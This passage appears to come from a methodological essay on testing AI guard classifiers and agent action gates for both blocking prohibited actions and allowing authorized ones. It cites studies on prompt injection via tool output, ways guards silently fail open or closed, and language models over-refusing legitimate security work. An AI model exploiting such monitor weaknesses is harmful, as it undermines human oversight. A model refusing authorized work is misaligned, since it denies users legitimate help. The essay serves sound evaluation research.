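| Llama Guard 3 | 81% | 10% | 1% | 71 | 80 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 99% | 76% | 14% | 23 | 85 |

All three guards distinguish harmful from harmless prompts in text, although WildGuard refuses nearly everything when the harmless prompts sound alarming enough. When the inputs came through the other channel, WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 each allowed all 300 (100 harmful, 100 hard benign and 100 ordinary), so their J was zero. GuardReasoner-VL still had a J of 18 points when the harmful inputs were compared with the hard benign ones, and 88 when they were compared with the ordinary ones.

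A tester who used only the harmful inputs would have recorded a 100% miss rate and concluded that the guards had judged badly. The benign inputs show that the guards gave the same verdict every time. But 300 identical verdicts can't show whether a guard ignored the inputs or never received them. Zhang and colleagues knew that the guards never received them, because both guards accept only text and the harness removed everything else before calling them.

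A tester can check this directly by logging what reaches the filter. Zhang and colleagues confirmed that the text channel held the same value for all 100 harmful inputs. When 100 different prompts reach the filter as the same text, its verdict on that text doesn't show how it treats the prompts.

### Timeouts and unreadable verdicts

A guard built on a language model sometimes takes too long to reply, or replies with text that the surrounding software can't interpret. A filter *fails closed* if it blocks the input whenever it has no usable verdict, and *fails open* if it lets the input through.

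*PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a filter that stops programmers from sending confidential data to coding agents. The filter fails closed, blocking a prompt if its classifier can't be reached, exceeds a time limit (ten seconds by default), or returns anything other than a recognized decision. The stated reason is that a leak is irreversible, while a false block only inconveniences the programmer. If the classifier went offline, the filter would block every prompt.

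Other systems fail open, meaning that they allow a call when the check fails. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026) tests software that enforces rules on agents, in which an enforced role fails open by default. The paper describes a defect that causes a refusal with the wrong reason when the role is set to fail closed, and no decision at all when it is set to fail open. It advises operators to choose the closed setting and to check a counter of the calls that the software never decided.

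Both defaults reduce discrimination by the same amount if errors are equally likely on harmful and legitimate inputs. Suppose a filter returns no usable verdict for a share e of its inputs:

- If it fails closed, each block rate r becomes e + (1 − e)r.
- If it fails open, each block rate r becomes (1 − e)r.

In both cases, J shrinks to (1 − e) times its original value. The table applies this to a filter that catches 80% of harmful inputs and blocks 5% of legitimate ones.

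| Share of errors | Default | Catch rate | False-block rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Either | 80% | 5% | 0.75 |
| 20% | Closed | 84% | 24% | 0.60 |
| 20% | Open | 64% | 4% | 0.60 |
| All | Closed | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| All | Open | 0% | 0% | 0 |

With the closed default, errors raise the catch rate just as random blocking does, here from 80% to 84%, even though the filter has got worse. In practice, errors may not be evenly spread. Long documents, for example, are more likely to time out, so the closed default may mainly block people who submit them.

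There are good arguments for failing closed in use. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026) cites Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 principle that a mechanism which works by excluding people tends to fail by letting them in, and that the failure may go unnoticed. *Bounded Loops* (2026) discusses gates that check whether an agent has finished its work properly. It rates a gate that accepts everything as worse than one that rejects everything, because the first certifies defective work.

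It is often unclear how many blocks come from technical errors rather than from the filter's decisions. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested an action gate that fails closed (blocks the action if the check fails) and ends the agent's run at the first block. On one benchmark, the gate lowered the share of benign tasks that an agent completed from 69.2% to 58.8%. The results table gives no count of timeouts or invalid replies, so the loss could come from wrong decisions, from errors, or from both, and the two causes need different fixes.

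The test's own code can make the same mistake. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* examines programs that use language models to look for security flaws in code. One of them, Rivian's ai-sast, treats any reply that doesn't begin with "TRUE" as a finding that the code is safe. If the model opened with a polite sentence before reporting a flaw, ai-sast would treat the code as safe. A guard with the same rule would allow everything if its model stopped beginning replies with the expected word.

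*Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) describes a test that read each guard's verdict from the probabilities of its "safe" and "unsafe" labels at a fixed position in the reply. One guard began its replies with two blank lines, so neither label had any real probability at that position. The test therefore reported a block rate of zero for a guard that blocked almost everything. The remedy was to add the two labels' probabilities in every run and treat a total well below one as a formatting failure instead of a result.

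That check requires access to the model's probabilities. Without that access, the tester has to read some raw replies. *When the Ruler is Broken* (2026), which traces a similar fault in a test on security logs, notes that the evaluation script finishes without any sign of trouble. Recording "no verdict" as a separate outcome would also have exposed both faults, provided the software could detect that a verdict was missing.

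### Removing part of the input

Once the log shows that the filter received the input and returned a valid verdict, the tester can find out what the verdict depended on by changing one part of the input and running the filter again. For instance, if changing the user's request never changes the verdict, the filter can't be using the request.

In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested 19 guards on 1,220 actions that agents had proposed, 868 safe and 352 unsafe. A guard normally reads the user's request, the agent's earlier steps and the proposed action. The researchers changed only the request, by translating it into five languages, rewording it in English and, for one guard, deleting it.

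Some guards give different verdicts on nearly identical inputs, so a changed verdict doesn't always mean that the edit to the request mattered. Demirkiran and Ernstberger therefore included a placebo, a copy of the request that differed only in its spacing. The table shows the share of verdicts that changed.

| Guard | Spaces changed (placebo) | Reworded by a person | Translated into Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|
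| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.7% | 2.4% | 2.8% |
| Nemotron 3.5 30B | 4.2% | 5.3% | 6.6% |
| TS-Guard | 4.5% | 6.4% | 9.3% |
| ShieldAgent | 1.6% | 7.1% | 8.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 12.7% | 14.9% | Not run |

Nearly all of gpt-oss-120b's verdict changes under rewording also occur under the placebo, which changes only the spaces. Without the placebo, it would look the most sensitive to wording. ShieldAgent changed half as many verdicts under rewording, but it changed so few under the placebo that the wording must account for most of them.

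An average can also hide a guard that refuses almost everything in one situation. When a user asked in English for the best-rated hotel in Paris, TS-Guard blocked 12% of the agent's 26 steps. When the request was in Turkish, it blocked 92% of the same steps.

The researchers ran Gemini 3.8 Flash three times on each action, with and without the user's request, and all 3,660 pairs of verdicts agreed. Either way, it caught 97.7% of the unsafe actions and blocked 1.2% of the safe ones, for a J of about 0.97.

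A blanket refuser would also have given identical verdicts with the request deleted, but its J would have been zero. A filter discriminates if it treats prohibited and legitimate inputs differently, whichever part of the input it uses. The agent's earlier steps contained enough information for this guard to tell them apart. In about 60% of cases, those steps repeated most of the important words of the request. In the others, the guard must have used different evidence, perhaps the planted instructions that the agent had read in a web page or file.

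Changing the language of a request can't affect a guard that works without the request, but such a guard also can't detect whether the user asked for an action. Suppose an agent is about to email a bank statement to an accountant. This is legitimate if the user asked for it, but an overreach if the user asked only for the account balance. If everything except the request is the same, the guard must give both cases the same verdict, so its J on such matched pairs is zero, however well it did on the benchmark.

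Demirkiran and Ernstberger's result supports the claim that the request made no difference to Gemini 3.8 Flash's decisions on this benchmark, where the other material was enough. It doesn't support their broader conclusion that the guard doesn't read the request, because the guard might use it when the other material doesn't settle the matter. They point out that a benchmark can't test whether a guard uses the request if the agent's notes already contain it. Matched pairs that differ only in the request could test this.

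Deleting text also shortens the input, which might affect a verdict by itself. A better comparison replaces the deleted part with neutral text of the same length. Zhang, Shen and colleagues used this control in their study of how written instructions affect agents. Agents took unsafe actions in 53.4% of harmful tasks when given relevant instructions and in 39.1% when given unrelated text of equal length instead, so length alone couldn't explain the difference.

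### When a statement of authorization goes with more refusals

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models refused requests more often when the user said the work was authorized, although testers may expect the opposite. The study examined 2,390 prompts from a competition in which student teams defend computer systems against professional attackers, so all of the prompts had a legitimate purpose. The models refused 21.8% of the prompts that mentioned authorization, for example by saying that the user was on the defending team, and 11.6% of the rest.

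The study covers three models released in 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B), not separate filters. The comparison is also observational, and students may have mentioned their authorization mainly when asking for something that sounded dangerous. In that case, the task rather than the statement could explain the refusals. The overall refusal rate of 12.2% implies that only about 6% of the prompts, or roughly 135, contained a statement of authorization.

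To separate the two explanations, Campbell and colleagues had a language model remove the statements while keeping the technical content, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence that the statements themselves matter, but the experiment lacks a control. The researchers describe rewriting prompts that models had already refused. If they reran only those, some refusals would have become answers by chance, and they don't report how many would have done so if they had resent the original prompts unchanged.

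Their method of counting refusals adds more doubt. It searched the answers for phrases typical of refusals, including warnings that something "could be misused". On a sample of 200 answers, it counted 50% as refusals, while human readers counted 35%. It might therefore count a helpful answer with a warning as a refusal, and models may well add more warnings when a prompt mentions authorization.

A filter shouldn't treat users as authorized just because they say they are, since an attacker can say the same thing. But a filter that becomes stricter when users claim authorization would penalize honest users for explaining themselves. To check for this, a tester can send each must-allow control three times: as written, with a statement of authorization, and with an unrelated sentence of the same length. If the system can verify a user's role, the tester should set that role through the system's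 permissions instead of stating it in the prompt, because a stated role only tests how the filter responds to a claim of authorization.

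## Controls for action gates: blocking the prohibited act and completing the authorized one

A guard classifier can often judge a text by its content alone, but an action gate usually can't, because the same command may be permitted in one case and prohibited in another. Yang gives the example of `kubectl get secret`, which displays a stored credential such as a password. An engineer may run it to repair a program, and an intruder may run exactly the same command to steal the password, so only the purpose and authorization differ.

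Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, tested whether language models take the source of an instruction into account. Ray took the final action from each of 123 tasks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks for testing agents, and showed it to the models twice, with identical wording. In one version the instruction came from the user, and in the other it came from a tool's output, where an attacker could have planted it. A model that ignored the source would rate the unauthorized version as riskier half the time. A model with 0.5 billion parameters scored exactly 50%, one with 3 billion scored 56%, and one with 7 billion scored 97%. As with Schwarz's matched prompts, ranking each pair correctly doesn't guarantee that one threshold separates the authorized versions from the unauthorized ones.

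An action that a gate allows can still fail, and a block may change what the agent does next. Ray ran 389 attacked tasks with and without a gate. The attack succeeded only without the gate in 34 tasks and only with it in five. For a second gate, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray attributes the new attacks to agents choosing different actions after a block, though ordinary variation between runs could explain some of them. Either way, a gate's verdicts on a fixed list of actions don't show how the whole system will behave, so testers also need to run complete tasks with the gate on.

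### Soundness and transparency

Ray defines two properties that a gate should have. Both concern an agent's *trace*, the sequence of actions that it actually carries out.

- A gate is *sound* if it never lets a prohibited trace happen, whatever the agent proposes.
- A gate is *transparent* if, whenever all of an agent's proposals comply with the policy, it lets them all through unaltered.

Suppose a policy caps payments to any one recipient at $100 a day. One agent proposes payments of $60 and $30 to the same recipient, which is within the cap. Another proposes a third payment of $50 as well, which brings the total to $140 and exceeds the limit.

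| Gate | Paid when the agent proposes $60, $30 | Paid when the agent proposes $60, $30, $50 | Sound | Transparent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps a running total | $60, $30 | $60, $30 | Yes | Yes |
| Blocks everything | Nothing | Nothing | Yes | No |
| Allows everything | $60, $30 | $60, $30, $50 | No | Yes |
| Blocks any payment over $50 | $30 | $30, $50 | No | No |

The last gate is unsound because it would allow three payments of $50. A gate that quietly changed the $60 payment to $6 would block nothing, but it wouldn't be transparent either.

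It follows from these definitions that a gate that blocks everything is sound but not transparent:

1. The gate carries out no actions, and doing nothing can't break a policy that only prohibits things. The gate is therefore sound.
2. If the policy permits at least one action, an agent can propose that action, and the gate will block it. The gate is therefore not transparent.

The first step depends on the type of policy. A rule such as "every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation" requires an action, and Ray shows that no gate can enforce it both soundly and transparently. If the gate allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, but if it blocks the payment, it may stop an agent that would have sent the confirmation next.

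Both properties cover every possible sequence of proposals, so no finite test can prove them, but one failed control can disprove either. The gate isn't sound if it allows a must-block control, and it isn't transparent if it blocks a must-allow control.

Gates that rely on a language model's judgment sometimes allow prohibited acts and sometimes block authorized ones. Operators may therefore want a guaranteed limit on the miss rate, the share of prohibited acts allowed, but a gate that blocks everything meets any such limit. Ray set thresholds for 23 judges, using 97 legitimate instructions and 35 attack goals from AgentDojo. When the method had to guarantee a miss rate of at most 5%, it chose thresholds that made all 23 judges block everything. The small sample is a likely reason, since the standard form of the method needs at least 19 harmful examples to guarantee 5%, and Ray used only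 half of the 35 at a time. With a 10% limit, the judge Gemma-2-9B missed only 1% of the attacks but blocked 78% of the legitimate instructions.

### Scoring the prohibited and authorized acts together

*Deny Without Disabling* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test called *authorization-paired evaluation*. Each test unit pairs a prohibited use of some data with an authorized use that the task requires. The two uses can involve the same customer record under opposite permissions, or two records of the same type, only one of which the agent is allowed to send.

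The tester records two results for each unit. D is 1 if the prohibited use happens and 0 if it doesn't. A is 1 if the agent completes the authorized use and 0 if it doesn't. The unit's score is

C = (1 − D) × A

C is 1 only if the system blocks the prohibited use and completes the authorized one. The average of C across all units is the system's *selective correctness*. In this invented example, a gate faces four units:

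| Unit | Prohibited use | Authorized use | D | A | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending an access code | Blocked | Completed | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sharing a customer's record | Blocked | Blocked | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Paying an invoice | Carried out | Completed | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Forwarding a contract | Carried out | Blocked | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The gate's selective correctness is 1 ÷ 4, or 25%. A gate that blocked everything would score zero because A would always be 0, and so would one that allowed everything, because D would always be 1.

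Testers have to calculate C = (1 − D) × A for each unit before averaging, where D is the share of prohibited acts that go through and A is the share of authorized acts completed. Suppose gate X blocks everything in half the units and allows everything in the rest, while gate Y makes every decision correctly in half the units and incorrectly in the rest. For both gates, D and A average 0.5, so multiplying the averages would give both a score of (1 − 0.5) × 0.5 = 25%. Calculated unit by unit, gate X scores 0% and gate Y scores 50%.

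If every uncompleted authorized use counts as a false block, Youden's J is the average of A minus the average of D. This is the share of units the gate gets right minus the share it gets backward, and it is zero for both X and Y. Selective correctness, by contrast, scores a backward unit the same as a half-wrong one. It also gives some credit for luck. A gate that blocks each action at random with probability b gets b × (1 − b) of the units right on average, which is 25% when b is one half, so a score of 25% may reflect no ability to tell prohibited actions from authorized ones.

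A low score may also come from errors by the agent. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues had agents reassemble a record from pieces before sending it. The system completed 14 of 40 authorized uses when a language model assembled the pieces, and all 40 when an ordinary program assembled the same pieces. Both setups used the same gate, which let no prohibited action through, so a tester who saw only the 35% completion rate might have blamed the gate for the model's errors.

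### Two values of the same type

Zhang and colleagues used paired units to compare three ways of reviewing an agent's draft report. Each of 32 scenarios contained two values of the same type, one the agent had to include and one it had to leave out. An attacking language model had up to 24 attempts to get the prohibited value into the report. The ranges in the table cover two types of attack, with 576 runs for each.

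| Method of review | Runs that disclosed the prohibited value | Selective correctness |
|---|---|---|
| By type of data | 11.5–12.2% | 0% |
| By each value's own permission ("object binding") | 2.1–2.8% | 96.5–97.0% |
| Object binding, plus a program that deletes the prohibited value | 0% | 99.5–99.7% |

Review by type withheld the prohibited value in about 88% of runs, which might look respectable on a test that measured only leaks. But it never withheld that value and completed the authorized use in the same run, because it couldn't distinguish two values of the same type. In a separate comparison with only one sensitive value present, review by type leaked nothing in 288 runs and completed 99.7% of the authorized uses. With a second value of the same type present, it got none of 288 runs right, while object binding got 282 right.

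The figure of more than 99% is strong evidence that paired tests can expose an indiscriminate gate, but it doesn't show that gates generally work that well. The system received a correct list of permissions and didn't have to infer them. The test also counted only word-for-word disclosures, so it would have missed a paraphrased value.

A gate also needs to check enough of the data together to detect a protected record. In another experiment, several agents each held part of a protected record, and a final agent proposed sending the whole record to a prohibited destination. A gate that checked the parts separately found no complete record and let 413 of 480 prohibited actions through, while a gate that checked them together let none through. Both gates completed 459 of 480 authorized actions, so checking the parts together did not block more of them.

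### Weaker results with real tools

Results were less clear when Zhang and colleagues gave agents simulated email, calendars and bank accounts adapted from AgentDojo. Their main test used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the agent in 24 scenarios.

| Result | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited action carried out | 21 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Task completed, by the benchmark's rules | 9 of 24 | 21 of 24 |
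| Exact authorized action carried out | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |

Task completion more than doubled even though the gate added no authorized actions, because the benchmark counts a task as failed if the agent does anything extra. In one example, the agent created the requested lunch appointment with and without the gate. Without the gate, it also forwarded a private email, so the task counted as failed.

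Selective correctness therefore depends heavily on how A is measured. With the gate, it is 5 ÷ 24, or 21%, if A requires the exact authorized action, and 21 ÷ 24, or 88%, if A uses the benchmark's own rule. The stricter figure probably understates the gate's performance, because an agent can sometimes finish a task without taking that exact action.

The test was also easy for the gate because the gate's rules specified the exact action to block, so it didn't need to work out which action was the attack. Sonnet 4.5 had carried out none of the original AgentDojo attacks in early trials, so the researchers wrote a version that told the agent to attempt both the task and the attack. The results show that the gate can stop a known action, but they don't show how often it would be needed.

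The results were worse with a different model, Qwen3-32B. The gate reduced prohibited actions from 20 of 32 to none, but completed tasks also fell, from 15 to 6. In a repeat on new tasks, the agent carried out only one prohibited action without the gate, so the gate had almost nothing to prevent. The agent completed 11 of 32 tasks both with and without the gate.

### Why an agent can succeed more often when the gate blocks most changes

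*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a system that turns a company's written policy into fixed rules for an action gate. The paper tests the system on τ²-bench, in which an agent handles simulated customer service. In the airline tests, the agent, Llama-3.3-70B, attempted each of 50 tasks five times, for 250 runs.

| Airline test, 250 runs | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Changes made to the airline's data | 413 | 28 |
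| Changes that broke the policy | 359 | 2 |
| Attempted changes refused | None | 250 |
| Runs that completed the task | 57 (22.8%) | 117 (46.8%) |

The gate refused about nine of every ten attempted changes, yet the success rate doubled because the benchmark scores a task by comparing the airline's data at the end of the run with the correct final state. If a customer asks for a cancellation that the policy forbids, the correct final state is no change.

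Only 28 changes went through, so at least 89 of the 117 successful runs changed nothing. Each task ran five times, so those 89 runs came from at least 18 of the 50 tasks. A gate that refused every change could therefore score 36% or more if the agent handled those conversations properly. That would easily beat the agent without a gate, even though an agent behind such a gate could never book a flight.

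The airline result doesn't show that NOMOS refuses changes indiscriminately. Most of the changes the agent made without a gate broke the policy. About two-thirds of the refusals were for lack of the customer's confirmation, which the agent could have requested before trying again. But the success rate doesn't show whether a gate is selective or refuses every change. A tester can fix this by reporting separately on the tasks that require a change, where a gate that blocks all changes scores zero. Running the whole test once with every change blocked would also show the overall success rate of such a gate.

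The retail tests are better evidence that the system can be selective. Another agent, gemma-4-26B, made 611 changes without the gate and 582 with it, while changes that broke the policy fell from 188 to 40. Its success rate fell from 52.4% to 50.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. Of its 239 successful runs without the gate, 52 broke the policy, compared with 11 of 229 with the gate.

Yu and colleagues also used a separate set of handwritten rules to check whether the refusals were justified. In a replay of the gemma agent's airline runs, these rules agreed with all 228 refusals, but some of the refusals were wrong. The airline's policy lets customers with basic-economy tickets upgrade their cabin if they keep the same flights, but both sets of rules refused such upgrades. The mistake was found only when a language model reviewed refusals against the full policy. Two rule sets can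 agree perfectly because they share an error, so the must-allow controls should come from the policy itself.

On AgentDojo, the gate interfered with some types of work far more than others. AgentDojo has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote one for each area.

| Area of work | Attacks that succeeded, without → with the gate | Normal tasks completed, without → with the gate |
|---|---|---|
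| Banking | 46.5% → 0.0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Travel | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |
| Office work | 7.3% → 0.0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 70.5% → 0.0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |

In the Slack tests, the gate stopped every attack, but the agent completed only three of 21 normal tasks, compared with 19 without it. The rules there allow the agent to contact only people, channels and web addresses that the user has named. Legitimate chat tasks often involve an address that the agent finds in a message, such as a link to an article that a colleague wants summarized. An attacker's link also arrives in a message, so the rule blocks both.

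### When "ask" means "stop"

Many gates have more verdicts than "allow" and "block". Version 2 of Yang's AgentTrust can also warn the operator while letting the action run, or hold the action for human review. A hold stops the work if no one is available to review the action.

| Verdict | With a person available | With an unattended agent |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | The action runs | The action runs |
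| Warn | The action runs, with a caution | The action runs, with a caution |
| Ask or review | The person decides | The action doesn't run |
| Block | The action doesn't run | The action doesn't run |

Yang reports that AgentTrust blocked no benign actions outright in 45,000 simulated steps, and presents this as the guarantee that makes the system fit for use. But a gate that returned "review" for every action would also have an outright block rate of zero. If no one were there to review the actions, none would go ahead, and the gate would in effect refuse everything.

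In the same work, the weakest of Yang's judges, a DeepSeek model, was tested on a set of 189 realistic actions. It blocked none of the benign ones outright but gave 31.0% of them a verdict other than "allow". That figure combines warnings, which let the action run, with reviews, which don't, so an unattended agent using this judge could lose anywhere from none to nearly a third of its legitimate actions.

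Suppose a gate gives these verdicts on 200 legitimate actions: 140 allowed, 20 allowed with a warning, 38 sent for review and 2 blocked. Its outright block rate is 1%. For an unattended agent, actions sent for review also count as blocked, so the false-block rate is (38 + 2) ÷ 200, or 20%. If warnings count as errors too, the rate is 30%. A tester who publishes the count for each verdict lets readers calculate the rate that fits their use.

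*Jev-Guard* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) tests a gate that returns "allow", "ask" or "block". If the score for "allow" is below 0.55, the gate asks instead, and in the automated runs both "ask" and "block" stopped the action. The agent completed 51 of 64 normal tasks with this gate and 57 with a language model as the judge. The gate stopped 25 actions in those tasks and the language model stopped three, but the results don't separate "ask" from "block". Some of the 25 might have gone ahead if a person had been there to answer.

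None of the 64 attacks in that experiment worked as a must-block control, because none achieved its full goal even without a gate. The runs could compare only how much normal work each gate allowed, and that difference, six tasks, may be due to chance.

### Gates that deny by default

A common security principle is to deny by default, blocking every action that no rule expressly permits, because nobody can list all dangerous actions in advance and some damage is irreversible. A developer might therefore object that a gate is supposed to block most actions, and that must-allow controls would only push people to weaken it.

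A policy that denies by default still has a list of authorized actions, and the tester can take the must-allow controls from that list. Blocking any other action is correct, so a gate can refuse everything off the list and still pass every control. A gate that refuses the listed actions too will fail the first must-allow control.

Such controls are needed because a gate can deny prohibited actions by accident. The gate that checked parts of a record separately let 413 prohibited actions through because it allowed whatever it didn't recognize. Denying by default would have stopped all of them, but it would also have stopped the 459 authorized actions, which the gate couldn't recognize either. To tell the two apart, the gate needed to check the whole record.

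A rule can also block the steps needed to satisfy it. When Yu and colleagues used a language model to draft rules from a retailer's policy, it turned "authenticate the user first" into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated. The rule also blocked the two tools that perform the authentication, so the agent could never have used any tool. An automatic check caught the mistake before the gate went into use. Testing one action at a time might miss such a rule, because blocking an unauthenticated request is usually correct. A must-allow control for this gate has to be a sequence in which the agent authenticates a user and then changes an order.

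Tests should also check that authorized actions are completed when permissions change during a task. In one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the policy changed after an agent had prepared its action. A gate that rejected outdated actions allowed nothing prohibited, but it also completed none of the 120 actions that the new policy authorized. When the agent instead prepared its action from the updated policy, it completed all 120 and still did nothing prohibited.

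Records of past work are an easy source of must-allow controls. Yu and colleagues apply new rules to the recorded actions from tasks that the agent completed before it had a gate. In a test for a telephone company, one draft rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in successful runs. It prohibited sending a payment request while a bill was overdue, which is when the company would want to send one. Someone still has to check the recorded actions against the policy, because a successful run can include a violation, as 52 of the retail runs did.

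A gate can pass every control on its list and still be of little use if the list is too short. On Slack, an early set of rules let the agent complete 12 of 21 normal tasks, but attackers got a harmful action through in 15 of 105 attempts. Yu and colleagues' compiler then repaired a rule that had never taken effect. This stopped all the attacks, but the agent then completed only three of the tasks. The operator must decide whether to accept that loss, add narrow exceptions, or keep the agent away from chat.

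## Why the same filter scores differently on different workloads

A filter's catch rate and false-block rate depend on its *workload*, the mix of inputs on which people test or use it. For example, the gate that Yu and colleagues built from written policies allowed most banking work but stopped most work on Slack, so neither result is the error rate of their system. Medical researchers have studied the same problem in diagnostic tests since the 1970s. They found that a test's accuracy changes with the patients in a study, and that following up only some of the results distorts the estimate of that accuracy. Both problems affect the published figures for Claude Code's auto mode.

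### Clear cases and borderline cases

CEA is a protein that some tumors release into the blood. *CEA Monitoring in Colorectal Cancer* describes a study of 358 patients with colon cancer. The share with a CEA level above 5 nanograms per milliliter rose with each stage, from 4% at stage I, the earliest, to 65% at the most advanced. In a separate group of 1,020 people at primary prevention clinics, fewer than 5% were above that threshold. With this group as the comparison, the same threshold gives a J of at least 0.60 for the most advanced cancers and about zero for stage I.

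This variation is called the *spectrum effect*. Ransohoff and Feinstein first described it in 1978, warning that a study can misrepresent a test if it covers too narrow a range of people with or without the disease (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, 2016). Many diseases are a matter of degree, and every measurement contains some error. An error changes the verdict only for people close to the threshold. A study that compares severely ill patients with healthy volunteers includes few such people, so the test makes few mistakes.

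Usher-Smith and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a test for bacterial infection. One study compares infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with patients from an orthopedic clinic, and reports a sensitivity and a specificity of 97%. A second study, in the general population, reports a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%, which lowers J from 0.94 to 0.64. If 10% of a doctor's patients have the infection, a positive result is correct 78% of the time by the first study's figures, but only 50% by the second's.

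Einhauser, Peterhoff and colleagues (2021) produced the effect deliberately in *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests*. They ran several COVID-19 antibody tests on 856 blood samples from residents of one German district, then repeated the analysis without the 241 samples that had borderline antibody levels. Every test looked better without them, and the sensitivity of one rose by nearly 10 percentage points from 85.3%. The new figures closely resembled those the manufacturers had published.

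A filter may have to judge how harmful a request is or how clearly a user authorized an action, and both are matters of degree. Almost any filter correctly sorts requests for bomb instructions and soup recipes, because both lie far from the boundary. Scores can fall sharply near the boundary. Schwarz's monitors had a J above 0.93 on clear cases but close to zero on some matched pairs.

Leaving out inputs with disputed labels makes a filter look more accurate, much as leaving out borderline samples does for a blood test. People tend to dispute the labels of borderline inputs, and filters make most of their mistakes on those inputs. A tester who recalculates a false-block rate without the disputed inputs should therefore publish both the original and the recalculated rate.

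### When reviewers check only the blocks

A diagnostic study needs a *reference standard*, a more reliable procedure that establishes who has the disease. For many cancers this is a biopsy, which doctors rarely perform on someone whose scan looks normal. Cronin and Vickers use 500 imaginary patients to illustrate the consequences in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (2008).

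| Scan | Patients | Biopsied | Cancers found | Cancers estimated in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. It correctly cleared only 35 of the 60 patients without cancer, a specificity of 58%. But three-quarters of the patients with abnormal scans had a biopsy, compared with a tenth of those with normal scans, so the data leave out most of the missed cancers, a distortion called *verification bias*.

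Begg and Greenes's 1983 correction assumes that, within each row of the table, cancer is as common in patients without a biopsy as in those with one. This gives the estimates in the last column, which total 117 cancers. Although the scan had looked sensitive but not very specific, its corrected sensitivity is 67 ÷ 117, or 57%, and its corrected specificity is 91%.

The correction has two weaknesses. De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues point out in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2011) that it fails if doctors chose patients for biopsy partly for other reasons, such as symptoms. The result also depends heavily on a handful of patients. If the 40 biopsies after normal scans had found one cancer instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would be 87%, and if they had found none, 100%.

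Users complain about a filter's blocks, and engineers investigate them, but hardly anyone looks at the inputs it allowed. An operator who reviews only blocks can calculate what share of them were correct but can't calculate the catch rate, because the misses are all among the allowed inputs.

Reviewing a sample of the allowed inputs helps estimate one of the two rates. Suppose a gate blocks 100 of 10,000 actions, and reviewers find that 60 of the blocked actions were prohibited and 40 were legitimate. They then check a random 300 of the 9,900 allowed actions, so each prohibited action in the sample represents an estimated 33 prohibited actions among all those allowed.

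| Prohibited actions found in the sample | Estimated misses | Estimated catch rate | Estimated false-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 33 | 65% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 66 | 48% | 0.4% |

The false-block rate barely changes, so reviewing real traffic is a good way to measure it. Two actions cut the catch rate in half. A tester needs a separate supply of must-block controls to measure the catch rate where prohibited inputs are rare.

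A related problem arises when researchers use one reference standard for positive results and a weaker one for negative results. De Groot and colleagues discuss a study of an arm-straightening test for broken elbows. Patients who failed the test had an X-ray, while those who passed usually received a phone call about a week later. An operator creates the same problem by having experts judge blocked inputs but counting allowed inputs as legitimate unless someone complains. Most of the harmful inputs that the filter missed would then be counted as correctly allowed.

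### What Anthropic measured in March 2026

Anthropic tested auto mode on three sets of actions, each from a different source.

| Test set | Where the actions came from | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | Employees' ordinary use of Claude Code | 0.4% of the benign calls |
| 52 real overreaching actions | Sessions in which an employee denied the action or someone flagged it afterward | 83% |
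| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Generated for the test, many of them disguised | 94.3% |

The gate's catch rate is 11 points higher on the synthetic attempts than on the real overreaches, which looks like a spectrum effect. The synthetic attempts send private data to an unknown server, which is usually wrong whatever the user said, while judging the real overreaches depends much more on what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the code's shared history.

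The 0.4% figure depends on how Anthropic labeled the 10,000 calls, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it did so. It may have assumed that employees' ordinary calls were all benign. In that case, any correct blocks among the roughly 40 were counted as false, which would make the true false-block rate somewhat lower than 0.4%. Alternatively, reviewers may have examined the blocks and removed the justified ones, which would make the figure depend on their judgment. A few unnoticed overreaches among the nearly 10,000 calls that the gate allowed would hardly change the rate.

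It is also unclear whether the 10,000 calls include ones the classifier never reviewed. Auto mode allows most actions, such as reading files, without consulting the classifier. If three-quarters of the 10,000 calls skipped review, the classifier would have blocked 40 of the 2,500 it reviewed, or 1.6%. A user who wants to know how often auto mode will interrupt ordinary work needs the rate over all calls, while a researcher comparing the classifier with another guard needs the rate over reviewed calls.

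The 52 overreaches include only those that somebody noticed. If the ones that nobody noticed are also harder for the classifier to recognize, its catch rate in real use is below 83%. Anthropic also used this set to tune the gate's first stage and to decide what the classifier should read, and scores on material that guided the design tend to be too high.

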